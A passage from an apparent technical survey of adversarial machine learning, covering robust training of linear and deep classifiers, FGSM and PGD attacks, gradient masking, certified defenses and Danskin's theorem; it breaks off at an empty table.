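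Besides speeding up training, the substitution can change its outcome. Balcan and colleagues consider data in which feature j averages μⱼ in one class and −μⱼ in the other. If |μⱼ| is at most ε, the attacker can cancel or reverse the average difference between the classes in that feature. Training on the substituted objective gives such features zero weight, but alternating between attacking the model and fully refitting it may never converge.

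### Regularization and the attacker's budget

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles regularization, the standard practice of adding a penalty on large weights to the training loss so that the model does not fit accidents of its training data. A norm-regularized support vector machine minimizes

c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) prove in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that this is also a robust optimization problem, but with a different attacker. The distances by which this attacker moves all the training examples, measured in the norm dual to ‖w‖, must add up to no more than a budget c. The proof assumes that no linear classifier labels every training example correctly.

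Moving an example by a distance d lowers its margin by at most d‖w‖, and the hinge loss rises by at most as much as the margin falls. The total loss therefore cannot rise by more than c‖w‖, however the attacker divides the budget. The attacker can achieve the full rise by using the whole budget on one misclassified example, because its hinge loss is already positive and so rises by as much as its margin falls. The assumption about the data guarantees that such an example exists for every choice of w and b. Without that assumption, the penalty is only an upper bound on the increase in loss.

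In the usual min-max objective, each example has its own perturbation ball, and the penalty stays inside the hinge loss. The next table shows the difference for three examples with weights (2, −1) and l-infinity perturbations.

| Margin before attack | Hinge loss before attack | Each example may move 0.3 | All examples share 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
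| **Total** | **1.5** | **2.8** | **2.4** |

The shared budget adds exactly 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 to the total, as the theorem requires. With separate balls, the increase depends on where the examples lie. The first example is so far from the boundary that attacking it adds nothing to the total.

Xu and colleagues consider separate balls too pessimistic because they allow the worst disturbance to affect every example at once. For separate balls to contain every attack that a shared budget c permits on n examples, each needs a radius of c, which allows a total movement of up to nc. The objection is reasonable when the disturbance is measurement noise, but weaker for evasion, because one spammer's changes to a message don't limit how much another spammer can change.

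Whether the penalty is inside or outside the loss also affects how training changes the weights. Doubling w and b doubles both the margin and ε‖w‖₁. If a classifier labels every training example correctly under attack, scaling up w and b drives the robust hinge loss to zero, so the objective constrains the direction of the weights but not their size. An external penalty c‖w‖ keeps pushing the weights toward zero even when the margins are large. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore call ordinary l1 regularization more "worst case" than adversarial training. They add that when a model fits its data poorly, the penalty inside the loss does not disappear, and adversarial training makes the fit worse.

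Adversarial training resembles regularization more closely in linear regression. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) show in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that the worst-case squared error on an example is (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖*)². For l-infinity changes, minimizing this error produces almost the same weights as the Lasso, a method that adds an l1 penalty to the squared error and sets many weights to zero. On records of 442 diabetes patients, the two sets of weights were nearly indistinguishable over a wide range of penalties. The methods differ when there are more features than examples. Adversarial training then fits the training data perfectly for every ε up to a threshold, whereas the Lasso has some training error for any positive penalty.

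### An attacker who deletes features

A defender facing an l-infinity attacker has reason to rely on a few strong features, since the weights on many weak ones add up to a large l1 norm. Relying on so few is a poor strategy against a spammer who can leave out the few words that give a message away.

Globerson and Roweis (2006) study this attacker in *Nightmare at Test Time*. For each input, the attacker may set up to K features to zero. Feature j contributes y·wⱼ·xⱼ to the margin, so the worst attack deletes the K features with the largest contributions. In the earlier example, the contributions are 2 and −0.5. Deleting the first feature lowers the margin from 1.5 to −0.5 and flips the predicted label.

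If sᵢ is the sum of the K largest contributions for example i, the worst-case hinge loss is max(0, 1 − yᵢ w·xᵢ + sᵢ). Sorting the contributions gives sᵢ for a fixed w, but training changes w, which can change the order. Globerson and Roweis therefore rewrite sᵢ so that it can be optimized together with w.

They first let the attacker delete fractions of features, with the fractions adding up to K. This does not help the attacker, because a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed region, and at every corner the fractions are all 0 or 1. The problem is now a linear program, and every linear program has a dual, a minimization with the same optimal value. Here the dual is

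sᵢ = min over z, v of K·z + Σⱼ vⱼ, subject to z + vⱼ ≥ yᵢ·wⱼ·xᵢⱼ and vⱼ ≥ 0.

The number z acts as a threshold, and vⱼ is the amount by which contribution j exceeds it. Suppose the contributions are 5, 3 and 1, and K is 2. A threshold of 3 leaves an excess of 2 on the first feature, so the total is 2 × 3 + 2 = 8, the sum of the two largest contributions. A threshold of 0 or 4 gives 9, and no threshold gives less than 8.

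The attacker's maximum has become a minimum, so the defender can minimize over w, z and v at the same time. With the usual squared-norm penalty on the weights, the result is a single convex quadratic program, which Globerson and Roweis call FDROP. With n examples and d features, its number of variables grows like n × d, compared with n + d for an ordinary support vector machine. They considered it practical for about a thousand examples and a thousand features.

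They also consider a weaker attacker, who must delete the same K features from every example. The training problem is still convex, but the attacker's choice no longer splits into one small problem per example, and they know of no efficient way to solve it. With 57 features and K = 10, an exhaustive search would have to check about 43 billion sets.

They compared FDROP with a linear support vector machine on small training sets. In an artificial problem with 20 features, one of them highly informative, the support vector machine's error rose as they deleted that feature more often, while FDROP's stayed roughly constant. They then used 12 pairs of digits that are hard to tell apart, with 50 training images per digit, and removed up to 150 of the 784 pixels from each test image. FDROP's error grew more slowly than the support vector machine's. On a public spam collection, with 50 training emails,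 FDROP did better even when they deleted nothing, probably because the support vector machine overfitted. On email from one researcher's own mailbox, it did better until they had deleted about 20 words. Beyond that, neither method did better than giving every message the more common label.

These results are better evidence about missing data than about an opponent. In the digit tests, Globerson and Roweis deleted pixels at random instead of choosing the worst ones, and they selected K using held-out images with the same number of deletions. The perturbation set may also include deletions that change the correct label. After the attacker removed 50 pixels, a handwritten 5 looked much like a 3, so keeping the original label may require the classifier to give the wrong answer.

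### Models that are not linear in the input

The exact solution is lost with kernel machines, which score an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. The score is linear in the parameters, so ordinary training is usually convex. But the score is nonlinear in the input, and Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* that the attacker's problem therefore loses the structure that made it easy. Xu's group had extended their theorem to kernel machines by letting the attacker move points in the transformed space where the score is linear, but Yadav and colleagues find that bound often too conservative. Their own approximation, for two labels and l-infinity changes, adds ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ to the log-loss on each example. The gradient of the score f at that example replaces the weights, and the approximation is accurate only for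 small ε.

For general two-label classifiers, *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) describes adversarial training as regularization that penalizes a kind of length of the decision boundary rather than the size of any weights.

In a deep network the gradient can change direction inside the ball. For example, suppose a network with one feature has the score 1 + x − 4·max(0, x − 0.1), and the input x = 0 has label +1. The slope there is 1, so an attacker with ε = 0.5 who uses the linear formula moves left to −0.5, where the margin is still 0.5. Moving right to 0.5 gives a margin of −0.1 and changes the predicted label.

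Penalizing the weights directly does not solve this problem, because it overstates what an attacker can do. A single change to the input usually cannot do the most damage possible to every unit in a network at once. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results on MNIST with adversarial training at ε = 0.25. When they used an l1 penalty on the first layer instead, even a coefficient of 0.0025 kept training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no benefit.

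Even with a formula for the worst change, the outer minimization would still be hard for a deep network, because the network multiplies the weights of successive layers together and its loss is not convex in them. But a deep network has the advantage that it can be flat around each training point and still give different answers at different points, whereas a linear score that separates two classes has to slope everywhere.

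## The inner problem: finding the worst perturbation

For a deep network, no formula gives the allowed change to the input that causes the highest loss, so an attacker has to search for it. Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Computing this gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as a training step.

### One linear step

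Close to x, the loss is roughly a linear function of the change δ:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) · δ.

The solution for linear classifiers then applies, with the gradient in place of the weights. In an l-infinity ball, the change that most increases this approximation is

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which normally lands on a corner of the ball. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to work on deep networks because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. With changes of 0.25 per pixel, FGSM made one of their MNIST networks mislabel 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

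### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient as it goes. Against an l-infinity ball, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random change δ inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ, and move each feature by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. If δ has left the ball, replace it with the nearest point inside. This projection cuts each entry back to the range from −ε to ε.
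4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In one line, each repetition is

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε).

Projected gradient descent is called "descent" because maximizing the loss is the same as minimizing its negative. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, explain that attackers use the gradient's sign because the gradient at a training example is usually too small for efficient progress. For an l2 ball, the attack moves a fixed distance along the gradient, and the projection shortens δ to length ε if it is longer.

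A small example shows why several steps can succeed where one fails. Suppose that near some input, a classifier with two features and two labels has the margin

m(δ) = 4 − 2δ₁ − δ₂ + 4δ₁δ₂,

and the attacker may change each feature by up to 1. The loss rises as the margin falls, so the attacker moves each feature against the slope of the margin. That slope is −2 + 4δ₂ for the first feature and −1 + 4δ₁ for the second. At the unaltered input, where the margin is 4, both slopes are negative, so FGSM raises both features by 1. But the margin at (1, 1) is 5, so the attack has made the classifier *more* confident in the correct label.

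PGD with a step size of 0.6 and a random start at (0.1, −0.2) does better:

| Step | δ before the step | Slopes of the margin | δ after the step | Margin after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, −0.2) | −2.8, −0.6 | (0.7, 0.4) | 3.32 |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.4) | −0.4, 1.8 | (1.3, −0.2), projected to (1, −0.2) | 1.40 |

After the first step, the slope for the second feature has changed sign, so the attack starts to lower that feature. A third step reaches (1, −0.8), where the margin is −0.4 and the label flips. A fourth reaches the corner (1, −1), the worst point in the square, with a margin of −1.

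The result also depends on the starting point. From (−0.5, 0.8), the first step leads to the corner (−1, 1), and PGD stays there because every small move away raises the margin. This corner is a local maximum of the loss, but its margin is 1, so an attacker who ran PGD only from this start would conclude that the input is safe. To guard against this, attackers usually run PGD from several random starts and keep the result with the highest loss.

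The perturbation set can also be a union of several balls, for example when the defender expects both l-infinity and l2 attacks. The defender can run a separate attack for each ball and keep the perturbation with the highest loss. Maini and colleagues instead try one step for each ball at every iteration and continue from the one that gives the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, training against this combined attack gave 47.0% accuracy under l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks together, compared with 40.6% for simpler combinations.

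### The restart experiment

The loss of a network with thousands of input features could have many local maxima, and PGD might often stop at a poor one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues took five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the l-infinity ball, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. They did this for ordinary networks and for networks trained on PGD examples.

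The runs ended at many different points, which were about as far apart as random points in the ball. The directions from the image to any two of them were nearly at right angles. Yet for any one image and network, the final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The loss dipped along the line between two maxima but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Final losses were much lower on the networks trained on PGD examples.

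This suggests that it matters little which maximum PGD reaches. However, the experiment covers only ten images and can't rule out a rare, much higher maximum. If PGD reached such a maximum from one starting point in a million, 100,000 restarts would miss it about 90% of the time.

Small differences in loss can also determine whether the predicted label changes. On the MNIST network trained with PGD, accuracy under a 40-step attack fell from 93.2% with one start per image to 90.4% with the best of 20 starts.

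### The first-order conjecture

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss will not find significantly higher maxima than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist every such "first-order" attack. They consider first-order attackers a natural class because nearly all large-scale machine learning relies on first-order methods. An isolated higher maximum matters less if no practical attacker can find it, and they compare this to cryptography, which protects only against opponents with limited computing power.

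Other attacks on their networks gave some support. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network labeled 45.8% of images correctly under 20 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy, and 46.8% under 30 steps on the difference between the scores of the wrong and correct labels.

The conjecture does not cover attackers who find good inputs without gradients. Mądry and colleagues expected even stronger protection against attackers who can only query the model, since such attackers have less information. That follows only if the gradients are informative, but a network can resist PGD because its gradients are useless.

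### When the gradient misleads

Training on FGSM examples can produce a network that resists FGSM but not stronger attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that such training cut their MNIST network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network the same way, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. It labeled 95.1% of images correctly under FGSM but 0.0% under PGD. Accuracy was still 95.0% when they added a small random step before FGSM, so that attack did not expose the weakness either.

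The network labeled 90.3% of unaltered images correctly and did better on FGSM images, which is a sign of "label leaking". FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change and produces only a narrow range of changes, so the network can learn to recognize them. In the two-feature example, the margin was also higher at the FGSM point than at the original input. With smaller limits, the loss is often close to linear throughout the ball, and FGSM then finds nearly the same examples as PGD.

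*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) attributes the failure to curvature. A defense trained against the linear approximation can make the gradient small at each training point while the loss curves sharply upward nearby. With this problem, which researchers call gradient masking, the approximation predicts little damage and the gradient no longer shows the direction of a successful attack, although one still exists.

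Even in networks without such a defense, the loss may be far from linear in the FGSM direction. Many networks are piecewise linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie on different linear pieces, and that the path between them crosses significantly more pieces than a path in a random direction. This is a reason to distrust a single step. The paper also concludes that it falsifies the assumption behind Goodfellow's linear explanation, which is too strong, because neighboring pieces can have nearly equal slopes and FGSM does fool ordinary networks.

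One way to detect masking is to compute adversarial examples on a different network and test them on the defended one. When Mądry and colleagues did this with FGSM examples from a separately trained ordinary network, the FGSM-trained network's accuracy fell to 53.7%, compared with 95.1% for FGSM examples computed on the network itself. A small gap in this direction proves little, since transferred examples also did more damage than direct ones on an ordinary network, where accuracy was 21.3% and 32.7% respectively.

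PGD is vulnerable to masking as well. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD against l-infinity changes of 0.3 also seemed extremely robust to l2 changes, because PGD could not find adversarial examples even at an l2 distance of 4.5, which is enough to change the digit a person would see. They then tried the decision boundary attack, which uses only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and moves toward the original while keeping the wrong label. It showed that the network was far less robust to l2 changes than PGD had suggested, though still more robust than an ordinary network.

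The likely cause is in the network's first layer. Only three of its 32 filters had any effect, and each compared single pixels with a threshold, returning zero for every pixel below it. If a pixel is more than 0.3 below the threshold, no allowed l-infinity change to it can affect the filter, so the protection in that norm is real. An l2 attacker can change a few pixels by much more than 0.3 and cross the threshold, but the gradient at those pixels is zero, which gives PGD no direction in which to move them. Biggio's PDF experiments had the same problem with neural networks whose scores were nearly flat.

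### Upper bounds on the worst loss

Every attack evaluates the loss at one point in the perturbation set, so it gives a lower bound on the worst loss. Raghunathan and colleagues warn that minimizing a lower bound can mislead training. The bound can be low because the attack missed the worst perturbation, so training may favor parameters that defeat the attack over parameters that make the model robust, as happened with the FGSM-trained network.

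Training on an upper bound avoids this danger. If the bound is too high for some parameters, the objective overstates their loss, and training moves away from them. A low enough upper bound also proves that no attack in the perturbation set can succeed. Researchers call such a proof a certificate, and they call training designed to make certificates possible certified training. Computing the worst loss exactly would be better still, but in 2018 this could take hours for a single example, even on networks with a few hundred hidden units.

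To get an upper bound, the defender lets the attacker choose from a larger but simpler set of outcomes. Suppose a network has the margin 3.5 − z₁ − z₂, where its two hidden units are

z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The function max(0, a) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The input is (0, 0), and each feature may change by up to 1. The lowest margin the attacker can reach is 1.5, for example at (1, 1).

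The simplest bound, interval bound propagation, tracks only each unit's smallest and largest possible values. Both z₁ and z₂ can be as large as 2, so the margin is at least 3.5 − 4 = −0.5. That bound is too low to certify the input. The margin cannot actually fall to −0.5, because z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 while z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, use a tighter bound that keeps some of the connection between the units. If the value a entering a ReLU lies between a negative number ℓ and a positive number u, they replace the bent graph of the ReLU with the smallest triangle that contains it:

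z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, and z ≤ u(a − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

In the example, ℓ = −2 and u = 2, so z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and z₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Adding these limits cancels x₂ and gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, which proves that no allowed change flips the label. The bound is below the true minimum of 1.5 because at (1, 0) the triangles let each unit output 1.5 when its real output is 1.

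All these constraints are linear, so the lowest margin for each wrong label can be found by solving a linear program. Solving all of these programs during training would take too long. Wong and Kolter use the dual of each program instead, because any valid dual solution, even a suboptimal one, gives a guaranteed bound. They compute ℓ and u layer by layer, then obtain such a solution from a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network.

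On MNIST with a limit of 0.1 per pixel, their network mislabeled 1.80% of unaltered images and 4.11% of images perturbed by PGD. The certificate guaranteed that no attack could raise the error above 5.82%, so the true worst-case error lies between 4.11% and 5.82%. Training took about five hours on one graphics processor, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

Raghunathan and colleagues developed a different bound for networks with one hidden layer. They use the largest l1 norm the gradient can have anywhere in the ball, rather than the gradient at x. Multiplying this maximum by ε bounds how far the margin can fall. To make the maximum computable, they let the slope of each hidden unit take any value between 0 and 1, then relax the resulting problem to a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices. The program depends only on the network's weights, so one solution works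 for every input. Their certificate limited the error on MNIST to 35% at the same ε, a much weaker guarantee than Wong and Kolter later obtained with a deeper network.

These bounds give little information about networks trained in other ways. For an ordinary MNIST network, Wong and Kolter's bound on the error was 100%, while PGD caused an error of 81.68%. Later in 2018, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang presented a tighter relaxation in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. It gave useful guarantees for three networks trained without regard to it, but the problem remains for networks trained on PGD examples.

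### Certified training in 2026

Interval bounds have worked best for training, even though they are the loosest kind. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to their relative smoothness, which makes the objective easier to minimize. Networks trained on interval bounds alone are easy to certify but much less accurate on unaltered images.

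Recent methods therefore combine the lower and upper bounds. A typical objective is

(1 − α) · (loss under PGD) + α · (interval upper bound),

where α here sets the balance between the two. This combination is not itself a bound on the worst loss. The guarantee comes after training from a separate program, a verifier, which uses tighter bounds. When these are not tight enough to decide a case, the verifier splits it into subcases, for example according to whether a particular ReLU is active, and bounds each one separately.

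*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) replaces the PGD part with imitating a teacher network already trained on PGD examples. The new network receives an attacked image and learns to match the teacher's output on the original. The table compares the paper's results with those of training on interval bounds alone. "Certified" is the percentage of images for which the verifier proved that no l-infinity change within the limit causes an error.

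| Images and limit | Interval bounds: unaltered | Interval bounds: certified | With teacher: unaltered | With teacher: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 98.9 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.5 | 56.0 | 79.2 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.5 | 35.3 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.8 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 28.2 |

The gains are large at small limits, but at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 certified accuracy has barely improved. SortNet, a network designed so that its output never changes by more than its input does, does better there, with 40.4%. A leading model in the RobustBench ranking labels about 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after attack at the same limit, but this accuracy is not certified.

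Melis's teacher shows the same gap. At 8/255, it labeled 42.0% of images correctly under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, which leaves open whether attacks exist on those images. The network trained with the teacher's help scored 36.7% under AutoAttack and 35.8% certified, so its true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point.

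Certified methods now work on much larger networks if they limit how fast the output can change with the input, as SortNet does. With that limit, a large enough margin guarantees that no small perturbation can flip the label. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to models with billions of parameters and reports better certified accuracy than earlier methods in nearly all its comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. De Palma notes that such methods are most effective for l2 perturbations, so they do not close the gap at 8/255 in the l-infinity norm.

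### Searching over binary features

PGD depends on small steps, but a detector that records only whether a keyword is present has no values between 0 and 1. For such features, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, propose a search called coordinate greedy. Their attacker wants to minimize

Q(x) = f(x) + c(x, xᵃ),

where f is the classifier's score, positive for malicious inputs, and c is the cost of changing the original input xᵃ into x. The search picks a feature at random, tries every value it could take, and keeps the one with the lowest Q. It repeats this until Q stops improving noticeably. If the final input still has a malicious label, the attacker gains nothing from the changes and sends the original.

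For numerical features, the same search takes a small gradient step in one feature at a time. For binary features, it uses only the model's scores, so it also works on models without a useful gradient.

Like PGD, the search can stop too early. Suppose a detector computes the score 1 + a + b − 4ab from two binary features, a and b. Each change from the original file, (0, 0), carries a penalty of 0.3.

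| Input (a, b) | Score | Cost | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Adding either keyword alone makes the file look more suspicious, but adding both lets it evade the detector. A search that starts from the original file stays there because each single change raises Q.

Li and colleagues therefore restart the search from random inputs. In this example, a random start succeeds half the time. The search succeeds from (1, 1) and fails from (0, 0). From either of the other two inputs, the result depends on which feature the search picks first. The chance that ten restarts all fail is about 0.1%.

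If the number of possible inputs is finite, enough restarts will find the best attack. That guarantee has little practical value for a detector such as SL2013, whose 6,087 binary features allow 2⁶⁰⁸⁷ vectors. But Li and colleagues found in experiments that the chance of missing the best attack fell quickly as they added restarts. This held for several types of classifier and for both binary and continuous features.

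## The outer problem: why training on the attacked input lowers the robust loss

PGD finds one high-loss input for each training example, but the defender has to lower the robust loss, which is the maximum loss over all allowed perturbations. Mądry and colleagues treat the attacked input as ordinary training data, although the resulting parameter change may make a different perturbation the worst one.

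### The training loop

One round of adversarial training works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of K training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ).
2. For each example, run PGD against the current network from a random start to get a perturbation δ̂ᵢ.
3. Compute the gradient of L(θ, xᵢ + δ̂ᵢ, yᵢ) with respect to θ, treating δ̂ᵢ as a constant.
4. Average these gradients and move the parameters a little way in the opposite direction: θ ← θ − (α/K) · Σ ∇θ L(θ, xᵢ + δ̂ᵢ, yᵢ).
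5. Draw the next batch and attack the updated network.

Without the attack, this is ordinary stochastic gradient descent. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 within a limit of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of size 2/255 within a limit of 8/255, so each update took eight gradient computations instead of one. They saw no benefit from using several random starts per batch, because the network is trained on each example many times and PGD starts from a new point each time.

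The loss on PGD examples fell steadily during training, with sharp drops on CIFAR-10 whenever the step size α was reduced. This suggests that the training loop works, but a low loss under the training attack does not prove it, as the FGSM-trained network showed.

The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, although ordinary training could make the same networks accurate. Larger networks had lower loss on attacked examples.

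### Danskin's theorem

For a single training example, write the robust loss as

φ(θ) = max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y).

A change in θ affects φ in two ways. It changes the loss at every δ, and it can change which δ is the worst. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s shows when the defender can ignore the second effect. It has three conditions:

- The perturbation set S is compact, which for a set of vectors means closed and bounded. Every norm ball is.
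- For every δ in S, the loss has a gradient with respect to θ.
- That gradient varies continuously with θ and δ together.

The loss does not have to be convex in θ or have a single peak in δ. Let S\*(θ) be the set of perturbations that reach the maximum. Under these conditions, the rate at which φ changes when θ moves in a direction h is

φ′(θ; h) = max over δ ∈ S\*(θ) of h · ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y).

If S\*(θ) contains only one perturbation δ\*, then φ has a gradient, and

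∇φ(θ) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ\*, y).

When there is a single worst perturbation δ\*, the gradient of the maximum φ is the gradient of the loss at δ\*, with δ\* held fixed. This is because φ is never lower than the loss at δ\*, and the two are equal at the current θ. The graph of φ therefore touches the graph of that loss from above, and if both are smooth where they touch, they have the same slope there.

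We can check this with the linear classifier with weights (2, −1), whose robust loss has an exact formula. For the input (1, 0.5) with label +1 and ε = 0.3, the worst input was (0.7, 0.8). With that input held fixed, the gradient of the hinge loss with respect to the weights is (−0.7, −0.8). The robust loss, 1 − (w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁, has the gradient −(1, 0.5) + 0.3 · (1, −1), which is also (−0.7, −0.8).

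The theorem applies only if the attacker maximizes the same loss that the defender minimizes, so it does not cover the BETA training of Robey and colleagues.

### Kinks and local maxima

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, partly because a ReLU has a kink at zero, so the loss does not have a gradient everywhere. They reply that the points without a gradient have measure zero, so a randomly chosen point would almost never be one of them, and they assume that training will never reach one either.

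However, the attacker does not choose the input at random. Within any region where a ReLU network is linear, cross-entropy is a convex function of the input, so it is highest at a corner of the region. For an l-infinity attacker, that corner is either a corner of the ball or a point where the input to some ReLU is exactly zero. The search for the worst input can therefore end at a kink.

In an artificial example, an attack that narrowly misses the maximizer gives the wrong slope. Suppose the loss is 2 − |θ − δ|, where θ is a number between −1 and 1 and the attacker may choose any δ in the same range. The attacker's best choice is δ = θ, so the robust loss is 2 for every θ and its slope is zero. But if the attack stops just short of θ, the slope computed at that δ is 1 or −1. Liang and colleagues use a version of Danskin's theorem for losses with kinks, which replaces the gradient with a set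 of generalized gradients, but the theorem still requires at least one true maximizer.

PGD may also stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues suggest considering a subset S′ of S in which the perturbation PGD found is the worst one. The theorem then applies to S′, and the training step lowers the loss against an attacker confined to S′. They argue that if the perturbation fools the network, lowering the loss at that perturbation is progress.

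This reply covers only part of S. The robust loss over all of S can stay the same or rise if a worse perturbation lies outside S′. The restart experiment is somewhat reassuring because PGD reached similar losses from 100,000 starting points. But Liang and colleagues warn that a point mistaken for the maximizer can give a zero gradient, which stops training. With the hinge loss, this happens when the attack ends at an input whose margin is above 1. The parameters then do not change, even if another allowed perturbation would change the predicted label.

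Maini and colleagues accept that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when PGD solves the inner problem only approximately. They rely instead on evidence that adversarial training works well in practice, at least against attacks within the perturbation set used in training.

### When two attacks are equally bad

Mądry and colleagues also drew a false conclusion from the theorem. Their Corollary A.2 states that if δ̄ is *any* maximizer and the gradient there is not zero, the negative of that gradient is a descent direction for φ, so a small enough step along it lowers φ. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) gives a counterexample.

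The proof takes h to be the gradient at δ̄. Since δ̄ is one of the perturbations in S\*(θ), the theorem gives

φ′(θ; h) ≥ h · h = ‖h‖² > 0.

This shows that φ rises along h. The proof concludes that φ falls along −h. That would follow if φ were smooth, because its rates of change in opposite directions would then have equal size and opposite sign. But when several perturbations tie for the maximum, φ can have a kink and rise in both directions.

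*Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023) gives the simplest case, the loss θδ with δ between −1 and 1. Its maximum over δ is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ gives the same loss, so an attack may return δ = 1, which gives a gradient of 1 with respect to θ. The training step then makes θ negative, and |θ| rises. This case can be called harmless because θ = 0 is already the best value.

The corollary can also fail when a better direction exists. Suppose that a model has two parameters and the attacker has two attacks, A and B. Measured from their common value at the origin, their losses are

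L_A = θ₁ and L_B = −2θ₁ + θ₂.

The gradient of L_A is (1, 0), and the gradient of L_B is (−2, 1). The table gives the change in each loss when the parameters move from the origin by the vector in the first column.

| Step | Change in L_A | Change in L_B | Change in the robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0), against the gradient of L_A | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| (2, −1), against the gradient of L_B | +2 | −5 | +2 |
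| (0.5, −0.5), against the average of the two | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| (−1, −3) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Training against either attack alone raises the robust loss, because the loss under the other attack rises. Averaging the two gradients does not lower the robust loss either. Only the step (−1, −3) lowers both losses. Shorter steps do not change this, because all the entries shrink in proportion.

Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties cause the same problem at ordinary step sizes. At θ = (0.1, 0.29), L_A is 0.10 and L_B is 0.09, so A is the only worst attack and Danskin's theorem gives a true gradient. A step of less than 0.005 along (−1, 0) lowers the robust loss, but a step of 0.01 raises it to 0.11 because L_B rises twice as fast as L_A falls.

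There is some evidence that near-ties are common. Cevher's *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning* compares perturbations that an attack found for the same example from different starting points. The perturbations were clearly different, but their losses were nearly equal and far above the loss on the unaltered input. Mądry's restart experiment had shown the same pattern, which supports using PGD for the inner problem but weakens the single-maximizer assumption that the outer step depends on.

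### A corrected direction

Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses several attacks for each update. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The defender finds several adversarial versions of the batch and computes the parameter gradient for each. DDi then finds the shortest weighted average of these gradients, using nonnegative weights that sum to 1. It scales this average to length 1 and moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

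In the example with two attacks, a weight of a on A gives the average (3a − 2, 1 − a). It is shortest at a = 0.7, where it equals (0.1, 0.3), so DDi moves along (−1, −3). In general, a small step along the negative of the shortest average, v, lowers the loss on every attack in the collection unless v is zero, in which case no direction lowers them all. DDi's weakness is that it can only account for the attacks it has found, while the set of maximizers may be infinite.

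Latorre's group compared DDi with PGD training on an artificial problem and on CIFAR-10. They first kept to the theory's conditions by using smooth functions instead of ReLUs and leaving out batch normalization. Batch normalization rescales each unit's output using its average and spread over the current batch, so the loss on one example also depends on the others. Under these conditions, robust accuracy rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and training was more stable.

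They then restored the omitted parts. On the usual kind of network, with both ReLUs and batch normalization, PGD training still performed better. Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain this. Cevher, who worked with them, remarks that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

Raina's group found another problem when they applied DDi to language models that classify text. The table shows the percentage of film reviews that one of these models, DeBERTa, labeled correctly before and after an attack that replaces words with synonyms.

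| Training | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
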